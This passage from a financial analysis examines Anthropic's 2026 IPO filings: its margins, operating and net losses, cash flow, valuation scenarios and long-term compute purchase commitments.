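Applied to the second quarter of 2026, the high margins fit the filed total easily:

| | If serving earns 70% | If serving earns 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $11.6 billion |
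| Cost of serving customers | $3.5 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Training and other computing | $2.1 billion | $3.8 billion |
| All computing and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $5.6 billion |

Training and other work would take between 38% and 69% of the total. In a rough model of Anthropic's capacity, 22V Research (2026) assumed that half of the capacity serves customers. If half of the expense also goes to serving customers, serving them cost $2.8 billion in the second quarter and the margin was 76%.

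A post on the forum LessWrong, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, reaches 83% to 89% from the cost of hardware. It also predicts that Anthropic uses 0.5 to 1 gigawatt to serve customers. If Patel's costs are yearly, that capacity would cost between $1.25 billion and $3.75 billion a quarter, which agrees with the table. This is only weak confirmation, because the post relies on a guess about the size of Anthropic's models and this check uses SemiAnalysis's costs.

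Estimates of Anthropic's gross margin for 2025 also appear to conflict. Tunguz puts it at 40% to 50%, while PitchBook's method gives −72% for the first nine months. Both can be right if Tunguz's figure excludes training costs.

PitchBook and SemiAnalysis disagree about which customers are profitable. PitchBook suggested that Anthropic might earn a margin of 15% to 25% on high-volume API customers and more than 60% on light subscribers. SemiAnalysis thinks the API is very profitable and that the most expensive subscriptions may lose money.

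The filing's figures are more consistent with SemiAnalysis's estimate of API margins. Usage fees made up 79% of revenue from January to September. At a 25% margin, serving those customers would have cost 59 cents per dollar of total revenue. Anthropic spent 48 cents per dollar of revenue on all its computing in the second quarter, so margins that low cannot have been typical.

Whether Anthropic loses money on a subscription depends on how much the subscriber uses it. Fireside Alpha reports that Anthropic's $200 monthly plan allows about $8,000 worth of use at API prices. If Anthropic's margin at those prices is 85%, serving that much use costs it $1,200, so it loses $1,000 a month on a subscriber who uses the whole allowance and breaks even on one who uses a sixth of it. Fireside Alpha puts the break-even point for such plans at 5.7% to 10% of the allowance, which implies a margin below 85%.

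High margins may not last. MBI Deep Dives considers a scenario in which competitors with more money accept a 30% margin on serving customers. They would have to cut prices by about half to go from a 67% margin to 30% at the same cost. Nishball and colleagues reply that customers keep paying for the best model, and that chips are too scarce for any one company to serve the whole market. Third-quarter results support their argument so far, since price cuts and discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by only about 3%.

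Even the companies find margins hard to predict. The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both fell short of their own gross margin forecasts (Muppidi, *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts*).

### Why costs grew faster than revenue in the third quarter

Anthropic's computing expense grew 78% in the third quarter, while its revenue grew 47%. Each additional dollar of revenue came with 80 cents of additional computing expense, up from 32 cents in the second quarter.

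The first amendment to the S-1 gives the main reason. Rijo quotes its statement that Anthropic used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts. That is about half of the quarter's computing spending. The other $4.9 billion was less than Anthropic spent on all its computing in the second quarter.

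A company whose sales grow faster than its contracted capacity can either turn customers away or rent more chips at the going market price, and Anthropic evidently rented more. It may also have used some of the extra chips for training, which brings in no revenue until the new model is on sale.

How much of the reversal was temporary depends on the size of the premium. The table shows what the third quarter would have looked like if Anthropic had paid its multi-year prices for the same chips:

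| Premium on short-term computing | Savings at multi-year prices | Margin by PitchBook's method |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $1.0 billion | 48% |
| 50% | $1.7 billion | 52% |
| 100% | $2.5 billion | 57% |

A premium of about 50% would explain the whole decline from the second quarter. If the premium was much smaller, Anthropic must also have been using more computing per dollar of revenue, perhaps because it was doing more training.

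Price cuts played a minor part. Anthropic estimates that it lost $600 million to them. With that money, the margin would have been 44% instead of 42%. It is unclear how much the end of SpaceX's discount contributed, because the passage Rijo quotes doesn't include a supplier's name.

PitchBook's test had a mixed result. The compute ratio got worse, but Anthropic kept more than half of the improvement it had made between the first and second quarters. PitchBook had predicted something similar in June, arguing that even if the discount explained half of the progress, the other half would remain.

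On 8 July, SemiAnalysis forecast that Anthropic would make a profit of more than $1 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*). The economist DeLong reconstructed the forecast as an operating margin of 10% on quarterly revenue of $11 billion to $12 billion. Revenue turned out to be $17 billion, but Anthropic had an operating loss under GAAP. The forecast was right only for adjusted operating income, which seems to be the measure SemiAnalysis meant.

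Long contracts avoid the short-term premium, but Kahn warns that Anthropic's fixed commitments would reduce its margins if demand slowed. If third-quarter revenue had been 10% lower and computing costs the same, the margin by PitchBook's method would have been 35% instead of 42%.

### What a valuation of $965 billion required

PitchBook also estimated how much free cash flow, the cash left after a business pays for its operations and equipment, Anthropic would need to generate to justify the $965 billion at which investors valued it in May. PitchBook assumed that shareholders demand a yearly return of 12% (the cost of equity) and that cash flow grows 3% a year forever after 2030 (terminal growth).

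Investors who want 12% a year on $965 billion need the company to be worth about $1,518 billion after four years. A cash flow that grows 3% a year forever is worth the next year's amount divided by 9%, the difference between the two rates. Anthropic would therefore need about $137 billion in 2031, or $133 billion in 2030:

> Value today = 2030 free cash flow × 1.03 ÷ (0.12 − 0.03) ÷ 1.12⁴

PitchBook gives a range of $120 billion to $135 billion for Anthropic's free cash flow. It assumed that a mature Anthropic would keep 30% to 35% of its revenue as free cash flow, and from this calculated 2030 revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion.

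It then set out three cases besides the one that investors had priced in:

| Case | Gross margin | Free cash flow margin | 2030 revenue | 2030 free cash flow | Value in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | below 35% | 15–20% | $150–200 billion | $25–40 billion | $180–290 billion |
| Base | 40–50% | 30–35% | $250–350 billion | $75–120 billion | $550–875 billion |
| Priced in | 40–50% | 30–35% | $345–450 billion | $120–135 billion | $965 billion |
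| Bull | 55% or more | 40–45% | $400–500 billion | $160–225 billion | $1,150–1,650 billion |

PitchBook's base case was thus 9% to 43% below the price that investors had just paid.

The formula reproduces the values of the bear, base and bull cases, but it also shows an inconsistency. A cash flow of $120 billion is worth $875 billion at the top of the base case, yet it is also treated as enough to justify $965 billion. Justifying $965 billion requires a cash flow of $133 billion, which at PitchBook's margins means revenue of about $380 billion to $440 billion.

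Lower margins and lower revenue contribute about equally to the fall in Anthropic's value in PitchBook's bear case. Starting from the middle of the base case, lower cash margins alone reduce the value by 46%, and lower revenue alone reduces it by 42%. PitchBook presents gross margin as the deciding variable and warns that a margin below 35% would reduce the value by 70% to 81%, but the bear case behind that estimate also assumes much lower revenue.

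The step from gross margin to free cash flow also looks optimistic. In the third quarter, Anthropic had 42 cents of each dollar left after computing costs. Sacra reports an adjusted operating margin of 15%, so roughly 27 cents went to other costs, not counting stock compensation and donations. To keep 30 cents as free cash flow, Anthropic would have to hold these costs, plus taxes and equipment, to 12 cents. The cloud companies' fees alone are about 8 cents. Anthropic could reach 30 cents more easily if training costs eventually grew more slowly than sales, but then its margin by PitchBook's method would be well above 42%.

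Other assumptions make PitchBook's requirement too strict. A company that had grown by more than 60% a year until 2030 would not suddenly slow to 3%, and PitchBook itself calls this assumption conservative. The required revenue changes enormously with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Free cash flow needed in 2030 | Revenue needed in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| PitchBook's | $133 billion | $380–440 billion |
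| Cost of equity of 10% | $96 billion | $275–320 billion |
| Cost of equity of 15% | $197 billion | $560–655 billion |
| Growth of 20% a year until 2035, then 3% | $68 billion | $195–225 billion |

If Anthropic grew 20% a year for five more years, it would need only about as much revenue in 2030 as it forecasts for 2028. PitchBook's figures are more useful for showing how the price depends on growth and margins than for setting a minimum that Anthropic must reach.

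The required revenue growth, which PitchBook called unprecedented, has also fallen. From PitchBook's base of $50 billion, revenue had to grow 62% to 73% a year to reach $345 billion to $450 billion. From October's run rate of $81 billion, reaching that range by late 2030 requires growth of about 44% to 54% a year.

Anthropic would need far more computing capacity to reach revenue of $380 billion to $440 billion. The 22V Research model projects revenue of $45 billion in 2026, which now looks too low, from an average of 2 gigawatts. It projects more than $200 billion a year from 7 gigawatts once tokens are cheaper. At that later rate of revenue per gigawatt, Anthropic would need about 13 to 15 gigawatts. At Patel's costs, computing would take 35% to 53% of the revenue, so the margins in PitchBook's base case are at least possible.

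### PitchBook's triggers

PitchBook was neutral on the price but listed findings that would change its recommendation. Some would move it to "overweight", meaning that investors should hold more than the usual share, and others to "underweight".

| Subject | Overweight if | Underweight if | What the filings showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | above 45% | below 35% | 45.1% in the first half and 42% in the third quarter, by PitchBook's method |
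| Revenue from related parties | below 15% | above 30% | Unclear |
| Profit and cash | a GAAP profit in at least one quarter | no positive free cash flow until after 2029 | Operating profit in the second quarter and positive free cash flow in the first half |
| Governance | clean conversion to a public benefit corporation | shares that concentrate votes with the founders | Both |
| Run rate at pricing | above $65 billion | below $55 billion | $81 billion at the end of October |

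The run rate trigger is the clearest. By the last published figure before the listing, Anthropic was $16 billion above the overweight threshold.

The original S-1 covered the first half of the year, when the gross margin was just above PitchBook's 45% threshold. A week later, the first amendment added the third quarter, which brought the nine-month margin down to 43%. PitchBook set its threshold for a margin that includes training costs, so SemiAnalysis's figures of 70% or 85%, which exclude them, would not count.

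Related parties are companies with close ties to Anthropic, here mainly Amazon and Google. No customer supplied more than 10% of revenue, so the two companies' own use of Claude made up at most 20%. That share was too small to meet the underweight trigger, but it may have been too large to meet the overweight trigger. If PitchBook meant to include sales to other businesses through the two companies' platforms, the share could be above 30%.

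Anthropic's operating income of $974 million in the second quarter met PitchBook's profit trigger, unless PitchBook meant net profit. Tully's figure of about $3.45 billion in free cash flow for the first half was a bigger surprise, since PitchBook had written in June that Anthropic had yet to generate any. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) confirms that the company is a public benefit corporation, but also that its founders' company will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders.

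The favorable triggers outnumber the unfavorable ones, but PitchBook drew up the list for a valuation of $965 billion. Tully wrote that by late October people expected $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. That is 22 to 25 times the October run rate, compared with 20.5 times in PitchBook's June note. By PitchBook's formula, a valuation that high would require about $250 billion to $275 billion of free cash flow in 2030, which is more than PitchBook projected even in its bull case.

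## Operating profit, net loss and cash

For the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million, an adjusted operating profit of $2.463 billion and a net loss of $23.291 billion. Over the first nine months of the year, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. These figures are consistent because each leaves out different costs.

The operating loss and the net loss are separate lines in the same income statement. Most of the figures below come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Operating expenses and the "other items" line are calculated from those figures by subtraction.

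| Third quarter of 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.956 |
| Operating expenses | −17.523 |
| Operating loss | −0.567 |
| Change in the value of convertible notes and similar contracts | −21.936 |
| Interest, taxes and other items | −0.788 |
| Net loss | −23.291 |

Anthropic's operating costs slightly exceeded its revenue. Most of the net loss comes from a single line item unrelated to customers, staff or computers.

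### Pay and donations in shares

Anthropic calculates adjusted operating income by adding two expenses back to its operating loss: $1.07 billion of pay in shares and $1.96 billion for matching employees' charitable donations, also in shares. The operating margin is −3% with these expenses and 15% without them.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026) gives the usual objection to leaving out stock compensation when calculating profit. Issuing new shares uses no cash, but it reduces existing shareholders' stake in the company and its profits. Without shares, employees would presumably also want higher salaries.

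Share pay will also continue. At the end of September, Anthropic had yet to record $32.3 billion of expense for restricted stock units, which are promises to give employees shares later. Spread over four years, a common period for such awards, that would come to about $2 billion a quarter, nearly twice the third-quarter amount. Share pay therefore doesn't fit Bloomberg's description of the costs that the adjusted measure leaves out. *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears* (Dina, 2026) reports that Bloomberg called them exceptional or one-time items.

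Defenders put more weight on cash. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic profitable and points to its positive cash flow, which stock-based pay doesn't reduce. Positive cash flow is good evidence that the company won't run out of money, but not of how much each share will earn.

Excluding the donations is easier to justify, because Anthropic could stop matching them and still serve its customers. With only the donations excluded, its third-quarter operating profit was about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue, which is probably a fairer measure of the business than either published figure.

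### Why a rising valuation appears as a loss

Suppose a startup borrows $100 from an investor and gives the investor a note that converts into ten shares. When a share is worth $10, the note is worth $100. If the share price rises to $30, the note is worth $300. A startup that carries the note at its current value must then record a debt of $300 and a loss of $200, even though it has paid out no cash. When the note converts, the startup issues ten new shares and the debt disappears. If the share price had fallen back to $10 before conversion, the debt would have returned to $100 and the startup would have recorded a $200 gain.

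The same thing happened to Anthropic on a much larger scale as its valuation rose in 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, attributes $72.4 billion of the first half's $80.7 billion net loss to the notes. The third-quarter charge was $21.9 billion, which also covers derivatives and SAFEs (agreements to issue shares later to investors who have already paid). That brings the nine-month total to $94.3 billion, out of a net loss of $104.0 billion. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives matching rounded figures.

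The existing shareholders do bear a cost, since the investor in the example receives $300 worth of shares for $100. But they accepted that cost when the startup agreed to the note's terms, and their own shares have also tripled in value. Investors in Anthropic record the increase as a gain. Augment relays a Fortune report that about half of Amazon's and Google's recent AI profit gains came from marking up their stakes in Anthropic.

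Because of these charges, the net loss can shrink while the business gets worse. 정 (2026) put a 65% fall in Anthropic's net loss from the second quarter to the third in the headline of *앤트로픽, 3분기 순손실 2분기 대비 65% ↓⋯매출 46.7% ↑*. The net loss fell because the notes gained less value than in the second quarter, even though the company went from an operating profit to an operating loss.

Without the charges, Anthropic would still have lost about $9.7 billion in nine months. Only $1.3 billion of that was operating losses. The remaining $8.4 billion came from other items below the operating line, mostly in the first half of the year. Mowshowitz wrote that the first-half loss "was the stock going up", which is about 90% right.

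Mowshowitz also considers the notes already converted in practice. Once they formally become shares, a higher share price will no longer produce a loss on them. OpenAI also had a gap between its operating and net results in 2025. According to Cape Fear Advisors, it lost $20.92 billion from operations, but its net loss was almost three times as large, at $60.4 billion.

### The dispute over the second-quarter profit

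Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 and lost money again in the third. *Anthropic's first profitable quarter came with a $66.3bn net loss* (Rijo, 2026) gives the second-quarter results from the amended filing, and subtracting them from the first-half totals gives the first-quarter results. The adjusted second-quarter figure is an estimate based on the 19% margin that Nolan reports and the $300 million increase from the second quarter to the third given in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026).

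| Billions of dollars | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 | 33.2 |
| Operating result | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| Adjusted operating result | about −0.6 | about 2.2 | 2.5 | about 4.1 |
| Net result | −14.4 | −66.3 | −23.3 | −104.0 |

On 20 May, the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic expected an operating profit of $559 million in the second quarter. The company had given investors this forecast during a funding round. Axios' *Two hours that changed AI* (2026) called the profit a turning point for the industry and noted that it would arrive two years ahead of Anthropic's internal projections.

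The next day, Ed Zitron, a writer critical of the AI industry, responded with *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle* (2026), which argued that the profit was "a result of accountancy" and came from SpaceX's temporary discount on computing. Zitron cited a passage in SpaceX's share-offering document, which Willison (2026) also quoted. The full fee was $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and the discount covered the start-up months of May and June 2026. Zitron suspected that the companies had chosen those two months to make the second quarter look good, and wrote that Anthropic's costs would again rise in line with its revenue at the full price.

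Others credited real efficiency. Quartz (2026) reported both the SpaceX discount and the expected fall in Anthropic's compute ratio. The Decoder's *Anthropic is about to become the first profitable AI lab* pointed to strong demand for coding tools, cheaper chips through Anthropic's deals with Google and Amazon, and the lack of a large free consumer service to subsidize. Augment wrote in June that nobody outside the company and its auditors could yet evaluate Zitron's claim.

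The full fee for May and June would have been $2.5 billion, so a 39% discount would equal the entire operating profit of $974 million. But neither company has published the reduced fee. The size of the discount also depends on how much capacity Anthropic received. If it had the use of half the chips and paid half the fee, it got no discount on the computing it used. Zitron doubted that the capacity came online gradually, because Anthropic loosened its subscribers' usage limits as soon as it announced the deal.

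Third-quarter results are a better test because the discount had ended. Anthropic's adjusted operating income rose slightly, to $2.5 billion. Between the first and third quarters, revenue grew 3.6-fold and computing costs grew 2.9-fold. If computing costs had grown as fast as revenue, as Zitron predicted, they would have been about $2.3 billion higher in the third quarter, wiping out nearly all of the adjusted operating income.

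Zitron was right that the operating profit might not last, though Anthropic had told investors the same. Rijo reports that the company attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to its $5.0 billion of short-term computing and to the donation matching. The $5.0 billion was the full cost of that computing, although Deutscher calls it a charge, which makes it sound like a one-time penalty. Either party can end the SpaceX agreements with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic may count them as short-term. If it does, SpaceX's full fee of $3.75 billion a quarter would make up most of the $5.0 billion, and Zitron would have named the right supplier.

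The donations were just as important to the loss. The expenses that Anthropic leaves out of its adjusted figure rose from about $1.2 billion in the second quarter to $3.0 billion in the third. A discount that ended in June can't explain this increase, which is larger than the $1.5 billion swing from operating profit to operating loss.

Anthropic also beat the May forecast by more than the usual comparison suggests. Rijo compares the $974 million with the forecast of $559 million, but also relays an account by Investing.com that the forecast left out pay in shares. The $974 million includes that pay as an expense, so the closest match is the adjusted figure of about $2.2 billion, almost four times the forecast. Higher revenue and lower computing costs than Anthropic had projected account for about $1.2 billion of the difference.

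The filing also resolves some of Zitron's doubts about Anthropic's revenue. Zitron guessed that the company might be counting prepayments as revenue before customers had used their tokens. US accounting rules don't allow that, and revenue under those rules was higher than the forecast.

Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said under oath in March that revenue to date exceeded $5 billion. Zitron also thought this was impossible to reconcile with reported revenue of $4.5 billion in 2025 and $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But the filed revenue for 2023 through 2025 totals $5.01 billion, so Rao was probably counting only to the end of 2025.

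### How cash flow can be positive

Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and $6.6 billion over nine months. The nine-month operating loss was $1.26 billion. Most of the difference comes from expenses that Anthropic paid in shares:

| Nine months to September 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | −1.26 |
| Pay and donations in shares, added back | about 5.3 |
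| Adjusted operating income | about 4.1 |
| Timing of payments, interest and other differences | about 2.5 |
| Cash flow from operations | 6.6 |

If Anthropic had paid its employees and the charities the same $5.3 billion in cash, its operations would have brought in only about $1.3 billion.

Timing accounts for some of the remaining difference. A business that pays $24,000 in January for a year of Claude seats gives Anthropic all the cash at once, but Anthropic can count only $2,000 of it as revenue that month. Anthropic also keeps cash longer when it uses computing power before paying for it. But a customer who uses Claude in September and pays in October adds to third-quarter revenue and not to third-quarter cash. These differences can be large while a company is growing quickly, and they shrink or reverse when growth slows.

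Interest probably adds to operating cash flow as well. Mowshowitz calculates from the S-1 that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. At an assumed interest rate of 3%, that balance would earn about $1 billion a quarter. US accounting rules normally count interest received as operating cash flow, so some of the $6.6 billion may have come from investing shareholders' money rather than from selling Claude.

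The same two totals show that the net losses have little to do with spending. Anthropic had used up only about $10 billion of the money it had raised since its founding, but its net loss in the first half of 2026 alone was eight times that.

Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion of liquidity at the end of September, including cash, short-term investments and an undrawn credit line. If the company still held about as much money as Mowshowitz calculated, most of the total was money it already had rather than credit. The total is about twice the $69.8 billion in purchase and lease payments due in the following 12 months.

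## The long-term commitments to buy computing power

By early November 2026, Anthropic had signed contracts to buy or lease about $895.4 billion of computing capacity and related infrastructure. That is nearly 14 times the July run rate, though the payments continue until 2045. Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not it uses the capacity.

### What outsiders knew in July

In July, outsiders knew about several of the big deals but not their total cost. Anthropic had announced in April that it would spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's technology over ten years, for up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported SpaceX's disclosure that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and that either company could leave with 90 days' notice. Together these two contracts come to about $145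 billion, a sixth of the November total.

Prices for other deals were missing. On 6 April Anthropic (2026) announced a deal with Google and the chip company Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, starting in 2027. In a filing quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*, Broadcom put the capacity at about 3.5 gigawatts and said its use depended on Anthropic's "continued commercial success". Cape Fear Advisors pointed out that the two largest deals, for cloud services from Google and Amazon, appeared in the suppliers' accounts only as part of much bigger totals.

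The reported total of Anthropic's computing commitments rose all autumn. IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese report relaying Reuters, gave at least $518 billion from the confidential draft in September. The public filing of 26 October left the total blank, so reporters added up the contracts themselves. Forlini (2026) arrived at $542 billion to $567 billion in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Kahn, writing in the same magazine on the same day, also included leases of chips and got as much as $750 billion.

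Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, warned against such totals because some of the amounts are minimum payments, some come from contracts that either side can cancel, and others depend on future deliveries. The same caution applies to the $895.4 billion total that Anthropic published a week later.

### When the payments fall due

EconoTimes gives the schedule from the amendment of 2 November. The amounts for the two later periods come from subtraction.

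| Period | Payments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $69.8 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $448 billion | $30 billion |

Payments probably keep rising during the middle period as suppliers finish new data centers. The average falls after 2030 because contracts expire, so the drop doesn't mean Anthropic expects to need less computing by then.

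The next amendment, eight days later, raised the total slightly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports $70.7 billion for the first year and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. These figures make the average for the middle period $117 billion.

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or 24%, is less certain than the rest, because either someone has a right to end the arrangement or it begins only if the supplier first obtains financing, facilities or official approval. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion falls due by September 2027.

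The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay, because those contracts don't fix an amount. Including these payments would bring the total above $1 trillion. Most of the money is for more TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, which Anthropic estimates will cost $125 billion to $150 billion. According to Zinner, the final price depends on how much capacity suppliers deliver, how Anthropic deploys it and what the chips cost.

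### The main contracts

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the terms for Google, Amazon and Microsoft. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives the SpaceX terms. The amounts for Broadcom, Nscale and Lambda are older and come from the breakdown of the October draft in *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Capacity | How Anthropic can leave |
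|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, cloud hosting | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | more than 1 gigawatt, according to reports before the filing | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | up to 5 gigawatts | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | several blocks, size unclear | After a breach, or for blocks that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
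| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | about 325,000 Nvidia chips in June, more since | 90 days' notice, from January and March 2027 |
| Broadcom, Google's chips | more than $160 billion | from 2027 | about 3.5 gigawatts | Unclear |
| Nscale and Lambda | up to $86 billion | Unclear | Unclear | Parts lapse if the supplier can't get financing or a site |

These contracts come to roughly $640 billion, even with SpaceX counted in full. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found another contract in the accounts of Akamai, an internet services company that Anthropic has promised to pay about $11.6 billion over seven years. The chipmaker AMD also has a contract, which depends on conditions including pricing and financing. But about a quarter of the total remains unexplained. Some of the amounts in the table may also have changed since.

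Some of the rest probably belongs to Anthropic Direct, the company's plan to rely less on cloud companies that compete with it. Partners find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the chips inside. Forlini gives the rent as $125.2 billion over five years, without interest. This may overlap with the Broadcom amount, because Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic.

#### Google, Amazon and Microsoft

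The three cloud contracts are the hardest to get out of. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, with some exceptions. The minimums average about $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11.0 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft. Rijo reports that Google's total minimum rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the filing and its first amendment.

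The minimum Anthropic must pay Amazon, $110 billion in total or $11 billion a year, would not cover all of the capacity in the announcement. If Dylan Patel's cost of $10 million to $15 million per megawatt is a yearly figure, 5 gigawatts would cost $50 billion to $75 billion a year, and $11 billion would cover roughly 1 gigawatt. Anthropic may buy up to 5 gigawatts, but the minimum does not commit it to buying that much.

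#### SpaceX

Anthropic and SpaceX amended their agreements several times until October, so the terms known in July are out of date. The price will rise from $1.25 billion to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the computing power, which Anthropic expects in December. That is about $37 billion a year, more than the minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined.

Either company can still leave the agreements with 90 days' notice, but neither can use this right until the initial periods end, in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. Anthropic could therefore leave both agreements, or SpaceX could withdraw the capacity, by about the end of May 2027. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote in May 2026 that the short term was SpaceX's idea.

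SpaceX's accounts show that Anthropic was already paying more in the summer. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, accounted for about $5.03 billion of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. Three months under the June terms would have cost $3.75 billion. The $5.03 billion almost equals the $5.0 billion that Anthropic spent on short-term computing that quarter. Neither company has confirmed the link, but SpaceX was very likely the main supplier of that expensive capacity.

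The $895.4 billion may not include the whole SpaceX contract. If Anthropic keeps the contract, it will pay SpaceX $34 billion to $37 billion in the year to September 2027. *Anthropic, Amended* assigns $45.8 billion of that year's $69.8 billion to longer-term contracts and $4.3 billion to conditional or terminable ones. The remaining $19.7 billion is about what Anthropic would owe SpaceX if it gave notice as early as possible. If the total includes only the months that Anthropic can't cancel, its payments that year could exceed $69.8 billion by about $15 billion.

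### Can the revenue cover the payments?

A better way to assess the $895.4 billion in commitments is to calculate how much revenue Anthropic would need in each period for that period's payments to equal 58% of revenue, the share that computing cost in the third quarter. Dividing the total by the $65 billion run rate compares 19 years of payments with one year of sales.

| Period | Payments per year | Revenue needed per year |
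|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $120 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $116 billion | $200 billion |

The first year's payments come to $69.8 billion, which Sean calculates is 1.03 times the third quarter's annualized revenue. Starting from $81 billion in October, the revenue run rate would have to grow about 7% a month to average $120 billion over the year. If it grew 4.5% a month, as in August and September, it would average about $104 billion, and the payments would take 67% of revenue.

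Slower growth would be enough for the later years. Revenue would reach an annual pace of $200 billion by May 2029, the middle of that period, if it grew 3% a month from October 2026. Anthropic forecasts revenue of about that much in 2028.

But without growth, Anthropic could not afford the contracts. If revenue stayed at October's pace of $81 billion a year, the payments would exceed it by about $35 billion a year. By the end of 2030 the shortfall, not counting salaries, would reach $114 billion, most of the money Anthropic had available in September. Even if all the conditional contracts fell through, payments before 2031 would average about $87 billion a year, still more than revenue, assuming those contracts are spread over time like the rest.

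This check is rough, partly because a payment and its expense can fall in different years, as when Anthropic pays in December for the following year's capacity. Anthropic will also surely buy more capacity than it has committed to. The three cloud contracts set only minimums, the extra $150 billion to $175 billion is outside the total, and Anthropic keeps signing new deals. The $200 billion figure therefore probably underestimates the revenue Anthropic will need to keep its compute ratio at 0.58.

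### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

By the end of September, customers had contracted to pay $13.8 billion, which would cover only about ten weeks of the first year's commitments.

Suppose Anthropic has revenue of $200 billion and pays $116 billion for computing. At the third quarter's rate of 27 cents per dollar of revenue, other costs are $54 billion, leaving an adjusted profit of $30 billion. Now suppose revenue falls by 20%, to $160 billion, and other costs fall with it to $43 billion. Anthropic can't cut its computing bill the way an ordinary retailer buys less stock when sales fall, so it still pays $116 billion and its adjusted profit drops to about $1 billion.

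Serving fewer requests would save little anyway, because most of the computing goes to research and training. Kahn reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. That is just over a quarter of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on computing, and it implies a margin of about 85% on serving customers, in line with the highest outside estimates. In a slump, Anthropic could move idle chips to research, but it would still have to pay for them.

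Anthropic acknowledged the problem in its filing: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". It has been trying to move large customers to multi-year contracts that they can't cancel, offering cheaper tokens in return for a fixed minimum spend. Such contracts would shift some of the risk to customers, but judging by the $13.8 billion, few seem to have accepted so far.

### The case for committing early

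Dario Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in, according to EconoTimes. The company loses customers to competitors if it orders too little and may be unable to pay if it orders too much.

Suppose a unit of computing power costs $100 under a long contract and $150 at short notice. Ordering early costs $100 whether or not Anthropic needs the unit, while waiting costs $150 if it does and nothing if it doesn't. Ordering early is therefore cheaper on average if the chance of needing the unit is above two thirds.

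If chips are too scarce for Anthropic to get the unit at short notice, waiting means losing the sale. At a margin of 85%, $100 of computing brings in about $667 of revenue, so ordering early would pay off on average even with only a 15% chance of needing the unit. This is a generous case because it assumes that Anthropic uses the unit to serve customers and not for training.

There is good evidence that computing power is scarce. In June, SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily find other customers for Anthropic's capacity "given the shortage of frontier AI compute capacity". SpaceX had a reason to say so, because it was arguing that it didn't depend on Anthropic. But Anthropic has since agreed to pay SpaceX two and a half times as much per month and to temporarily give up its right to leave, which a buyer with plenty of alternatives would be unlikely to do.

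Anthropic plans to replace the expensive short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity from Anthropic Direct, according to Nolan. It tries to keep some flexibility by securing buildings and power early and ordering chips only when it has a better idea of how many it needs.

Amodei said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile. It therefore orders only as much capacity as it is about 90% likely to need, which is far more cautious than either calculation above. This caution makes sense because ordering too little would reduce profit somewhat, while ordering far too much could bankrupt the company.

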